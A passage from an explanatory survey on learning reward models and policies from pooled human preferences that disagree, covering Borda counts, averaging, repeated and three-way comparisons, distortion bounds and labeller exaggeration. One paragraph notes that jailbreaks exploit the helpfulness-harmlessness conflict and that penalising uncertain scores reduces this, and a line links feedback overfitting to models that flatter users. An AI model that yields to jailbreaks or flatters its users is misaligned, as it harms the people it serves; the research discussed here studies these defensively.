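Pooled choices from people with different preferences usually don't fit any Bradley-Terry model exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, giving each pair a weight that depends on how often people compared it. The choice of pairs therefore affects the learned scores, even with unlimited data.

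Another example from Shirali and colleagues shows that a small change can alter which response wins. Two equally common types of reader choose among three responses, which could be a list, a narrative and a diagram.

| User type | List | Narrative | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the list and the narrative appear equally often. If the diagram makes up 2% of the alternatives, the narrative gets the highest score, but at 4% the list does. The list and the narrative are almost tied against each other, but showing the diagram more often helps the list because the list beats the diagram 57% of the time, while the narrative beats it only 52% of the time.

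Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that near-duplicate responses can change the scores standard training learns. This could easily happen by accident, because language models tend to write the same answer in several wordings. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others. Developers would then have to decide how to measure similarity.

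Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one question, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Of the respondents, 45% leaned Republican, 48% leaned Democratic, and 7% leaned neither way or did not say. Shirali and colleagues estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group gave it, then calculated what pairwise comparisons would show.

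When all four answers appeared equally often, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first and people with no stated leaning ranked second. The Borda winner changed when a fifth of the probability of being shown was shifted from some answers to others.

Changing how often the answers appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, and the top answer for 136. For half of the questions whose ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the probability between answers was enough. The ranking stayed the same for the other 80% of questions. The respondents never compared pairs of answers, so these results depend on the model that Shirali and colleagues used to simulate their comparisons. The vehicle question also asked people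 about their own plans, not which answer an assistant should give everyone.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide spread as a sign that something missing from the data may affect how people judge that response. The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains, and a low figure suggests that hidden context matters.

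Researchers tested the method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train chatbots. Raters had preferred helpful and honest answers in one part of the data and answers that did not comply with harmful requests in the other. The model was trained on both parts without information about which instructions each rater had followed. It detected this hidden context and predicted more uncertain scores where the two aims conflicted.

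Many jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to answer harmful requests) worked by exploiting this conflict. When Siththaranjan and colleagues penalised responses with widely spread scores, the reward model ranked jailbroken responses higher much less often. These results date from 2023 and don't show how well the method would protect current systems.

A wide spread does not show what is missing or who disagrees, and it may not measure the disagreement accurately. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method in a broad class, which includes most practical ways of fitting a model, can reliably use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much people's reward differences vary. The predicted spread therefore depends partly on assumptions built into the model.

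### The argument for averaging

If Borda count is a poor target, developers need another. Shirali and colleagues look for a rule that combines the types' rewards for each response into one number and ranks the responses the same way for every set of reward functions that fits the data. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards, plus a constant, meets this requirement. They weight everyone equally, which gives the average, because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

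The proof rules out choosing the summary that gives the worst-off type the highest reward, because choices determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant. With the rewards in the first table, the worst-off type gets 0 from a short or long summary and 1 from a medium one, so this rule chooses medium. Now add 10 to every reward of the brevity and moderate readers. No reader's choices change, but detail readers are now the worst off under every summary. They get 0 from a short summary, 1 from a medium one and 4 from a long one, so the rule chooses long. Adding 10 to the detail and moderate readers' rewards instead would make it choose short. Adding a constant to a type's rewards raises the average reward by the same amount for all three summaries, so their order by average reward stays the same.

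This is a limit on what we can learn from choices, but it does not prove that averaging is fair. Other evidence could show how well off each type of reader is. For example, detail readers might report that they cannot do their jobs with a medium summary, while the other readers say they could manage with any length. The assistant would then have a reason to treat detail readers as worst off, even though nobody's choices had changed.

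The proof also covers only rules that score a response using the rewards for that response alone. It does not cover rules based on regret, the difference between what a person gets and the best she could have had. Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards does not change her regret. In the example, a short or long summary leaves some type with a regret of 4, while a medium one leaves no type with more than 3. Tossing a coin between short and long keeps every type's average regret at or below 2.

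*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) uses a criterion of this kind, which minimizes the largest regret. This criterion has its own weakness, which is that a person's regret depends on which options are available. If the assistant could also write an annotated summary that only detail readers loved, their regret over every other summary would rise.

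Averaging assumes that one point of reward means the same for every type. But a person's picks determine only the product of how strongly she feels and how reliably she acts on it. Suppose detail readers are twice as careful as everyone else, and their real rewards are 0 for short, 0.5 for medium and 2 for long. They would make the same picks as before, but the averages across all types would be 1.33, 0.83 and 0.67. An assistant that ignored this difference in care would count the detail readers' preferences twice as heavily as it should.

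People can also agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether to average them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off would choose the first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) aims instead to give each group a share of the outcomes in proportion to its size. For the summary readers, this might mean writing a summary of each length a third of the time. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The choice matters in cases like the Pell Grant, where even an average could favour the majority if its small gains added up to more than the minority's losses.

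### Why anonymous picks do not reveal the average

Even a developer who has decided to use the average reward cannot always learn it from anonymous picks. In a second population, everyone values medium 0.013 points above short and long. This population and the first, with its three types of reader, both choose medium over either alternative 50.3% of the time and split evenly between short and long. But medium has the highest average reward in the second population and the lowest in the first. An assistant that receives one anonymous pick from each reader cannot tell the populations apart, however many readers it has.

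Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with the rewards, as long as there are at least two types and two responses. Halpern and colleagues identify an exception: if the probability rose linearly with the difference in reward, the average probability would reveal the average difference. The logistic curve flattens as the difference grows, so it loses information about strong preferences.

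### What two answers from one person add

Pairs of answers from the same reader can separate the two populations. Suppose each reader compares medium with long for two similar documents, and makes each choice independently given her reward function. If everyone has the same rewards, the probability that a reader picks medium both times is 0.503², or about 25%. With three types, it is (0.047² + 0.731² + 0.731²) / 3, or about 36%. This method requires a record of which two answers came from the same person, but not that person's name or type.

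Shirali and colleagues use this extra agreement to estimate how much people's reward differences vary. Let d be the average reward of one response minus that of another, and V the variance of this difference across people. The probability that a random person picks the first response is then approximately

σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Standard DPO keeps only the first term, as if everyone had the same rewards. The second term corrects for disagreement.

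This correction is not always enough. For medium against long, d is −1/3 and V is 3.6. The first term alone predicts that medium will win 42% of the time, and adding the second raises this to 49%, close to the true 50.3%. But 50.3% is above one half, and the formula can produce such a value here only if d is positive. A learner that used it would therefore still rank medium first. The approximation works best when people's preferences are not too strong or too different. In a small simulation with three types, the correction moved DPO towards the responses with the highest average reward, and making it stronger than the theoretical value helped further.

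A developer who can get an answer from every type on each pair can learn the average exactly, given enough data, by keeping only the comparisons on which all the types agree. If their picks are independent, the odds that they all choose medium rather than all choosing long are exp(−3 + 1 + 1), or 0.37. The exponent is the sum of the types' reward differences, so dividing it by three gives the average difference. Medium wins 27% of these unanimous comparisons, which correctly places it below long.

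But the method uses only the comparisons on which the types agree, about 9% of those between medium and long, and discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on the picks and reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid this waste by learning a separate reward function for each type and averaging them, but they then have to train and store several models.

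Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's chatbot data. They replaced the human picks with those of three simulated types of people, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium. With anonymous picks, the reward model matched the true average reward on 89.6% of test cases and DPO matched it on 67.4%. With unanimous picks, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. The simulated preferences depended only on length, so the test does not show how much the method would help when people disagree about content.

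### How much average reward is lost

An assistant may not need the best policy if it can find one nearly as good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a method falls short by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method achieves. In the summary example, the best average is 4/3 and writing only medium summaries achieves 1, so the ratio is 1.33. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations.

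They put every person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β to measure how reliably people choose. Dividing the rewards in the summary example by 4 puts them on this scale, with β = 4. At that value, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best 98% of the time.

If each person gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

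At β = 4, this is about 2.07, so any method developers use will achieve less than half of the best average for some population, even with unlimited data.

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this analysis. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, it grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with β. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit for a given β if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other.

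Nash learning from human feedback does better in the worst case. It looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's responses. Its distortion is about β/2 for large β, which is close to the minimum possible, and this guarantee still holds with the drift penalty. But it would not help in the summary example. Without the drift penalty, the resulting policy would write only medium summaries, because they beat both alternatives.

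These bounds describe the worst case, so they do not show how much a typical group of readers would lose. They also depend on the scale from 0 to 1, which sets reward levels that cannot be inferred from choices. If everyone in the summary example received 10 extra points whatever the assistant wrote, the ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.03, although the readers would make the same choices and lose the same number of points.

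### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) proposes a way to learn the average from anonymous picks. The method looks for a reward function that predicts as many picks as possible, based only on which response in each pair scores higher, regardless of the size of the gap.

The method works if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every deviation from the average reward function, the opposite deviation is equally common. Suppose a response is better by d on average, and two people differ from this average by e and −e. Their probabilities of picking it are σ(d + e) and σ(d − e), which add up to more than 1 exactly when d is positive. The majority therefore picks the response with the higher average reward. Strong disagreement can bring the majority's share closer to one half, which causes errors in a method that fits the size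 of the share, but the share for the better response stays above one half.

One test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people. Each was a persona based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and the language model GPT-4o-mini predicted each persona's preferences for 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. Each reward function was a direction in a space of text features, and the error was the angle between the learned direction and that of the true average reward function. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle was about 63° for standard reward learning and 41° for the sign estimator. The learned function disagreed with the true average on roughly 13% of pairs with standard reward learning and under 8% with the sign estimator.

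The sign estimator also beat a method that used the simulated people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups, even though those people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. An angle of 41° is still a large error, and a language model's predictions may differ from what the real people would choose. The conference version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the estimator also made better predictions than the standard method on real human feedback.

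The method also has practical drawbacks. Its error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. Finding the exact best fit is computationally hard in general, so the paper uses a smooth approximation.

In the summary example, the sign estimator would make the same mistake as standard training. It would give medium the highest score because a majority picks medium over both short and long. The symmetry assumption fails because detail readers strongly prefer long to medium, while no equally large group prefers medium to long as strongly. Anonymous picks would not reveal this failure, because a population in which everyone slightly preferred medium would satisfy the assumption and make the same picks.

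## How much a feedback channel can reveal about disagreement

A feedback channel consists of the answers a person may give and how the system records them and passes them to the learner. Most of the failures so far come from anonymous binary comparisons, in which a person must choose between two summaries and the system doesn't record who chose. Other channels carry more information, and a simple count gives an upper limit on how much more.

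One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A forced choice between two summaries therefore carries at most 1 bit. Picking a favourite out of three carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A full ranking of three has six possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

If there are 16 equally common user types, finding out which one a reader belongs to takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so she must make at least four forced choices or rank at least two sets of three. This assumes she never makes a mistake and each question splits the remaining types evenly. If she picks the summary she likes better only 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a difference of 1 point, each pick carries at most 0.16 bits and she needs about 25. All the answers have to come from her, because single answers from a thousand other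 readers might show how common each type is, but not which type she is.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby made a related point about control in 1956 with his law of requisite variety. A controller needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different ones. An assistant that can write only three kinds of summary cannot properly serve four types of reader who each need a different kind. But if three kinds are enough for all 16 types, the assistant can stop asking once it has sorted readers into three groups, which two well-chosen forced choices could do.

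### A limit that more data does not remove

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, uses this kind of counting to bound how well any system can learn from feedback. In Cao's model, what a person wants shapes an internal judgment, which shapes the feedback she gives. Each step can lose information. The capacity C is the smaller of the amounts of information the two steps can carry, averaged over contexts.

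Suppose there are M equally likely things a person might want, and a response that suits one of them is wrong for all the others. If a wrong response costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the average cost is at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M,

with C measured in bits. For 16 types and one forced choice, this gives 1 − 2/4, so the assistant must be wrong at least half the time. The true figure is worse. One answer can sort the readers into only two groups, so the assistant can be right about at most 2 types in 16 and is wrong at least 87.5% of the time. With a ranking of three, the formula gives a minimum error of 10%, while the true minimum is 62.5%. The bound is loose for small numbers like these, but it shows how the requirement grows: each doubling of the number of types calls for up to one more bit.

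The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot push the error below this limit. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each example involves a new person or task and that the system sees one feedback signal before it responds. Four answers from the same reader would count as a single, richer signal with a larger capacity. The bound limits what an assistant gains by collecting one pick each from more readers, but it does not rule out gains from asking one reader several questions.

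The model also assumes that examples are independent and that the possible targets are clearly separate. But real readers' wishes overlap, and a summary written for one type of reader may be nearly as good for another. Cao leaves measuring human capacity to future work, so nobody can yet put a measured value into the formula. Cao also suggests that once a system has learned everything the channel conveys about people's values, more training makes it fit quirks of the feedback, which would be consistent with reports of models that flatter their users.

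### Three explanations for an even split

Counting bits does not show which distinctions the answers can make. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies this for a single question, such as whether a short or a long summary of a report is better. In its model, a reader may prefer the short summary, prefer the long one, or give a non-binary answer, which covers ties, abstentions, refusals and statements that the two cannot be compared. Each reader gives each answer with a stable probability.

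Let m be the probability that a reader prefers the short summary minus the probability that she prefers the long one. If she would say "short" half the time, "long" 30% of the time and "neither" 20% of the time, her m is 0.2. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ, the average direction, is the average of m over all readers.
- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between readers.
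- α, the non-binary share, is the average probability of a non-binary answer.

Recorded answers can vary even when readers have no persistent disagreement. If every reader had an m of 0.2, their answers would still vary, but τ would be 0 because the readers would not differ from one another.

A forced choice hides the non-binary answers. If a reader with no preference tosses a fair coin, as Saravanan and colleagues assume, the share of readers who pick the short summary is (1 + μ)/2. An even split means μ is 0, but at least three very different populations would produce it.

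| Population | τ | α | Readers who switch when asked again | Readers who abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks on a whim | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always want short, half always want long | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and all toss a coin | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The first three columns describe things an anonymous forced choice cannot show. The last two show what other channels would record.

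For an uneven split, Saravanan and colleagues derive the exact possible ranges, which are 0 to 1 − |μ| for the non-binary share and 0 to 1 − α − μ² for persistent disagreement. Suppose 60% of readers pick the short summary, so that μ is 0.2. It could be that 60% firmly want short summaries and 40% firmly want long ones, or that only 20% want short ones and the other 80% don't care and pick at random, splitting evenly. An assistant with a million anonymous picks could not tell these populations apart, and any test based on such picks would be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

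The fair coin is an optimistic assumption, because readers with no preference may favor whichever summary comes first. Suppose nobody has a preference, the short summary always appears first, and 60% of readers choose the first one they see. The assistant would then calculate a μ of 0.2 when the true value is 0, so it would be wrong even about the average, inferring a preference for short summaries where none exists.

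### Asking again and allowing people to abstain

Asking the same reader the same question twice reveals τ. If a short pick scores +1 and a long pick scores −1, the product of two independent picks by a reader with a given m averages m². Across all readers, the product averages to the mean of m², and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m, which is τ.

τ is twice the difference between the chance that two different readers disagree and the chance that one reader, asked twice, disagrees with herself. With a 60–40 split, two readers chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. If readers who answer twice switch 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.20), or 0.56.

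Repeated forced choices do not reveal α, because a reader with no preference tosses a coin both times, and her picks look like those of a reader who chooses on a whim. Letting readers abstain reveals α, which is the share who abstain, and μ, which is the share who choose short minus the share who choose long. But a single round does not reveal τ, since readers who choose on a whim and readers in two equal, fixed camps would both split evenly with no abstentions.

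Each population calls for a different action. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule with two thresholds. If α is above its threshold, the assistant should ask further questions or hold back. If α is low and τ is above its threshold, it should personalise. If both are low, it should treat the disagreement as noise and average it out. The thresholds depend on how much a developer minds annoying readers with questions and how much it minds giving them the wrong kind of summary, so the mathematics alone can't set them.

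Saravanan and colleagues tested the rule on three simulated populations that made the same forced choices. The right action was to average in one, to personalise in another and to ask further in the third. A learner that saw only anonymous picks chose the right action about as often as it would have by guessing. A learner that also saw repeats could recognise when to personalise, but confused the other two cases. One that saw abstentions instead of repeats could recognise when to ask further, but could not tell when to average and when to personalise. Only a learner that saw both could reliably choose among all three actions.

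### How far the test carries over to real readers

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* is a workshop paper that tests its estimates on data simulated from the same model its proofs assume. The tests confirm that the estimates work when the model is right, but they provide no evidence about people.

The guarantees also require a lot of data. For one question, with populations as far from the thresholds as in the simulation, a 95% guarantee of choosing the right action requires about 36,000 single picks, 9,000 pairs of repeated picks and 570 answers with abstention allowed. The guarantee is conservative, and the simulation used only 512 single picks and at most 64 of each other kind. But these numbers are for one pair of summaries of one document, so an assistant that writes new summaries every day would have to assume that similar questions have similar values of τ and α, an assumption the paper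 does not make.

The most doubtful assumption is that a reader's two answers are independent once her type is known, because people remember what they said. Suppose every reader picks at random the first time. When asked again, 60% remember their answer and repeat it, while the rest pick at random again. Only 20% of readers switch, but different readers disagree half the time, so the formula gives a τ of 0.6 when the true value is 0. The assistant would then personalise for readers who have no lasting preference.

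Circumstances can have the same effect. If a reader is in a hurry when she answers twice in one sitting, the hurry affects both answers, and the assistant would mistake it for a lasting difference between her and other readers. If the assistant waited a few weeks before asking again, she would remember less and her circumstances would be less likely to match, but her values might have changed. Asking about a similar document would also reduce the effect of memory, but she might see a difference between the documents that the assistant does not.

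Even a correct τ does not show why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that a stable difference between readers might reflect their values or merely how they understand the instructions. Similarly, α does not distinguish a reader who finds two summaries equally good from one who is torn between them, like the undecided people in Flanigan and Si's study. Separating these cases would require more buttons or a short written reason.

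### Choosing among three summaries

Repeats require a person to answer twice. Chidambaram and colleagues study what a developer could learn from a single answer per person if the question offered a choice among three items, which they call a "ternary" preference. Saravanan and colleagues use "ternary" for a response that gives one of three possible answers about two items, so the two papers recommend different changes to the question.

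An example with two populations of readers who never make mistakes shows what a third item adds. In the first population, half the readers rank the summaries short, medium, long, and the other half rank them long, medium, short. In the second, half rank them medium, short, long, and the other half rank them long, short, medium.

| Question | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Short or medium? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
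| Medium or long? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Short or long? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Favourite of the three | Short 50%, long 50% | Medium 50%, long 50% |

Forced choices between two summaries cannot distinguish the populations, however many readers answer. The difference could matter to an assistant looking for a compromise, because everyone's second choice is the medium summary in the first population and the short summary in the second population.

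Asking each reader for a full ranking would show the difference, but so does asking for a favourite. Together, the favourites and the pairwise shares determine how common each of the six rankings is. For example, readers who prefer short to medium either rank short first or rank the summaries long, short, medium. The share who rank them long, short, medium is therefore the share who prefer short to medium minus the share whose favourite is short. This is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the first population and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in the second.

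Chidambaram and colleagues use a model that allows for readers' mistakes. Each response has a list of features, such as its length and tone, and each person has a list of weights, written β. Her reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. When she chooses from several responses, she picks each one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two responses, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Chidambaram and colleagues aim to recover f, the distribution of β across the population.

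If each person makes one forced choice between two responses, f is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it. If half the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every pair of responses splits 50–50, whatever β is. Asking each person for a favourite out of three removes this ambiguity. Suppose length is the only feature, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for the short, medium and long summaries, and half the readers have a weight of 3 while the other half have a weight of −3. Each group picks the medium summary about 5% of the time. If nobody cared about length, everyone would pick it a third of the time. One answer from each reader is therefore enough to distinguish two opposed groups from a population with no preference.

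Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. With at least three options, single choices determine f if three further conditions hold. Very large weights must be rare enough, which is true of most common distributions. The features of the responses must vary freely in every direction around zero, and the responses a person sees must be unrelated to her weights.

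The last condition holds when a developer assigns questions to labellers at random, but fails when an assistant gets feedback on whatever its readers request. If the readers who want detail mostly send in contracts, the assistant cannot easily tell whether a preference for long summaries comes from the readers or from the contracts. The proof also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave other kinds of reward as an open question. Using repeated answers requires no such assumption about rewards, so a developer must trust either a formula for how people choose or the independence of their repeated answers.

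Many varied forced choices from one person could also reveal her weights. But she would need to compare at least as many pairs as there are weights, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of weights. The calculation also uses her probability of choosing each option, which a single pick does not show.

### Sorting people into types

Chidambaram and colleagues also give an algorithm, EM-DPO, that looks for user types in the data. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each assumed type, and alternates between two steps.

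1. For each person, it uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable it is that she belongs to each type, given all her choices.
2. It trains each copy by DPO on everyone's choices, giving more weight to people who probably belong to that copy's type, and updates its estimate of how common each type is.

For example, the reader who picked two long summaries in the first Bayesian calculation is 88% likely to want detail, so her choices would get a weight of 0.88 in training the copy for detail readers and 0.12 in training the copy for brevity readers. The developer has to decide how many types to look for, and the result can depend on the starting point.

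One experiment used 990 short personality descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy". Three types of simulated people chose the descriptions that suited them. The second type had exactly the opposite preferences to the first, the case that forced choices cannot resolve. Each simulated person answered once. The table shows how often the best model for each type predicted that type's choices.

| Training method | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
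|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three helped with the opposed types, as the theory predicts. The improvement is modest, since guessing would be right half the time and knowing the true types would be right over 75% of the time. For the third type, choices among three did slightly worse than choices between two, and a single model for everyone did best of the three practical methods. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they claim that choices among three with EM-DPO perform best on both of their measures.

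In a second experiment, simulated people answered according to opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each answered 32 two-way questions, so the algorithm had much more data per person. Compared with one model for everyone, it predicted choices better for Britain and Pakistan but worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Chidambaram and colleagues then trained a single policy from the results, repeatedly giving more weight to whichever type had the most regret. This reduced the largest regret of any type from 3.18 to 1.73.

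### How many times to ask the same person

Two answers from each person reveal how much people differ, but they may not show which response has the higher average reward. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many answers from each person are needed to determine this. They rank AI models by average utility across users and tasks, and let each user compare the same two models on the same task d times.

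Let p be the probability that a particular reader picks the first summary. If every reader answers once, the data reveal the average of p. If every reader answers twice, the share who pick the first summary both times reveals the average of p² as well. With d answers, the data reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to the power d, and nothing more. The reader's difference in reward is log(p / (1 − p)), divided by a number for how reliably she chooses. This logarithm can be written as an endless sum,

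(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …,

and each extra answer supplies one more term.

In the earlier example of a pooled score with three types of reader, medium summaries beat long ones in 50.3% of anonymous picks, although their average reward is a third of a point lower. Averaged over the three types, the sum is 0.006 after one term and 0.010 after two, which wrongly puts medium ahead. It is −0.004 after three terms, which has the right sign, and −0.026 after four, which is still far from the true difference of −0.33. A developer would also need a very large number of readers to tell −0.004 from zero.

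Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to get right. Aiyer and Shao show that an obvious method, which estimates each user's utilities separately and averages them, needs a number of repeats that grows as 1/Δ². This method forces each estimate into the range of possible utilities, which biases the average. With better methods the number grows only as log(1/Δ), and no method can make it grow more slowly. Halving Δ quadruples the repeats for the first method but adds only a fixed number for the others.

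That fixed number depends on how reliably people choose, which β measures here. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, one of the paper's formulas guarantees that the error from stopping the sum early is below 0.05 after 8 answers if β is 1. If β is 4, as in the summary example on that scale, the guarantee takes 96 answers. (Chidambaram and colleagues instead use β for a person's weights.) Reliable people need more repeats because their picks nearly always go the same way, which makes a strong preference hard to tell from a very strong one.

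A randomised method reduces the average number of comparisons each user has to answer. For each user it draws a random number of repeats, usually small, and gives extra weight to the later terms when it reaches them. In simulations it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user, but a few users still had to answer many times.

Even two answers per person to the same question can be hard to get. Aiyer and Shao point out that LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users for its January 2024 dataset. Users therefore cast fewer than three votes each on average, and those votes could all be on different comparisons. The analysis also assumes that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same known reliability, and that repeated answers are independent, but nobody gives 96 independent answers to the same question. For large numbers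 of repeats, the result is better read as showing how little a few picks reveal about average utility.

### Strength of preference

Picks reveal little about how strongly people feel, but a developer could try to infer strength from patterns in many picks. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) does this without asking anyone how strongly they feel. Standard DPO uses a fixed number for how sharply people respond to a difference in reward. MixDPO treats that number as random and learns its distribution along with the policy.

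In this method, all readers still share one reward function, so they can differ in how much they care but not in what they want. Picks alone may not support that assumption. Suppose three summaries are spaced 1 point apart, and every reader prefers the fuller ones. Half the readers care a little, with a sensitivity of 0.2, and half care a lot, with a sensitivity of 3. The fuller summary wins 75% of comparisons when the gap is 1 point and 79.8% when it is 2. Now suppose everyone cares equally, with a sensitivity of about 2.4, but a fifth of readers prefer the briefer summaries. The fuller summary again wins 75% of the time at 1 point, and 79.5% at 2. A developer could hardly tell these populations apart from pooled picks, but in the second, the assistant would consistently fail the readers who prefer brevity.

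Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on small language models and used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, to judge the results. On the PRISM dataset, a 2024 collection of conversations and ratings from people in many countries, one version raised the share of answers that beat a baseline from 51.1% to 62.3%. On Anthropic's chatbot data, the same version did much worse than ordinary DPO, lowering the share from 69.3% to 58.2% for one language model and from 71.6% to 54.9% for another. A second version, which assumes a different shape for the distribution, improved on DPO in both datasets, though by less on PRISM.

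The learned spread of sensitivities shrank quickly on Anthropic's data and more slowly on PRISM and another dataset chosen for its diversity. Imai and colleagues treat the spread as a measure of how much people vary in the strength of their preferences. The spread may be a useful warning that a dataset contains disagreement, but the summary example suggests that some of it could come from people who want opposite things.

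### Richer answers cost more and are easier to exaggerate

These channels can take more effort than a forced choice between two texts. Ranking three summaries means reading a third one and thinking harder about the order, but it provides more information for the amount read. A ranking carries up to 2.6 bits for three texts, or about 0.86 bits per text, compared with 0.5 for a forced choice. An abstain button adds no reading. Repeats are the most wasteful for the reader, since she has already answered the question, but Saravanan and colleagues intend them only for a small subset of the data. An assistant could collect ordinary picks most of the time and ask a few readers the same question again weeks later.

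Exaggeration is harder to deal with. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of online ratings, where people post extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view. The paper considers a channel in which labellers divide probability among the possible answers, such as 70% for the short summary and 30% for the long one. A formula then pools everyone's probabilities into one policy.

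Suppose the policy is the simple average of what two readers say they want. One wants short summaries 70% of the time, and the other wants them 20% of the time. If both are honest, the assistant writes short ones 45% of the time. If the first reader claims to want them always, the figure rises to 60%, which is closer to what she wants. The second can respond by claiming never to want them, which brings it down to 50%. Both answers the assistant has received are now extreme and false. Another formula in the paper multiplies the probabilities instead of averaging them, so a single reader can rule out a summary for everyone by giving it a probability of 0.

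Park and colleagues state that their mechanism leads labellers to report truthfully, while the pooled result maximises a measure of overall welfare. They borrow a strict standard from auction theory, under which honesty must be each person's best strategy whatever the others report. In the auction setting they start from, each participant has a definite value for every possible outcome. Park and colleagues also assume that labellers are rational to some degree and may know how the system will pool their answers.

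These assumptions suit a person who knows exactly what she wants and is trying to get it, but the reader who is torn between completeness and brevity has no settled value to report. Honest reporting also wouldn't help with a reader who has missed an invented fact, since her sincere answer is already wrong. A reader who misunderstands the mechanism may exaggerate anyway, out of a habit learned from other rating systems.

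Forced choices limit how much readers can exaggerate in each answer, but detail readers in the pooled example could still gain by always picking long over medium. Personalising the summaries removes much of the motive, because a reader whose answers affect only her own summaries gains nothing by claiming to want more detail than she does. The motive returns when many people have to share one result, such as a bulletin sent to everyone.

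## What people reveal through ratings, conversation and stated values

Many datasets contain several people's judgments of the same pair of answers, so researchers can see how often people disagree, but it is harder to see why. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, either declaring a tie or marking a slight or strong preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

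Three of the researchers read samples of the contested pairs and recorded what seemed to have divided the annotators. A pair could have several causes. These were the main ones:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
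| One answer refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

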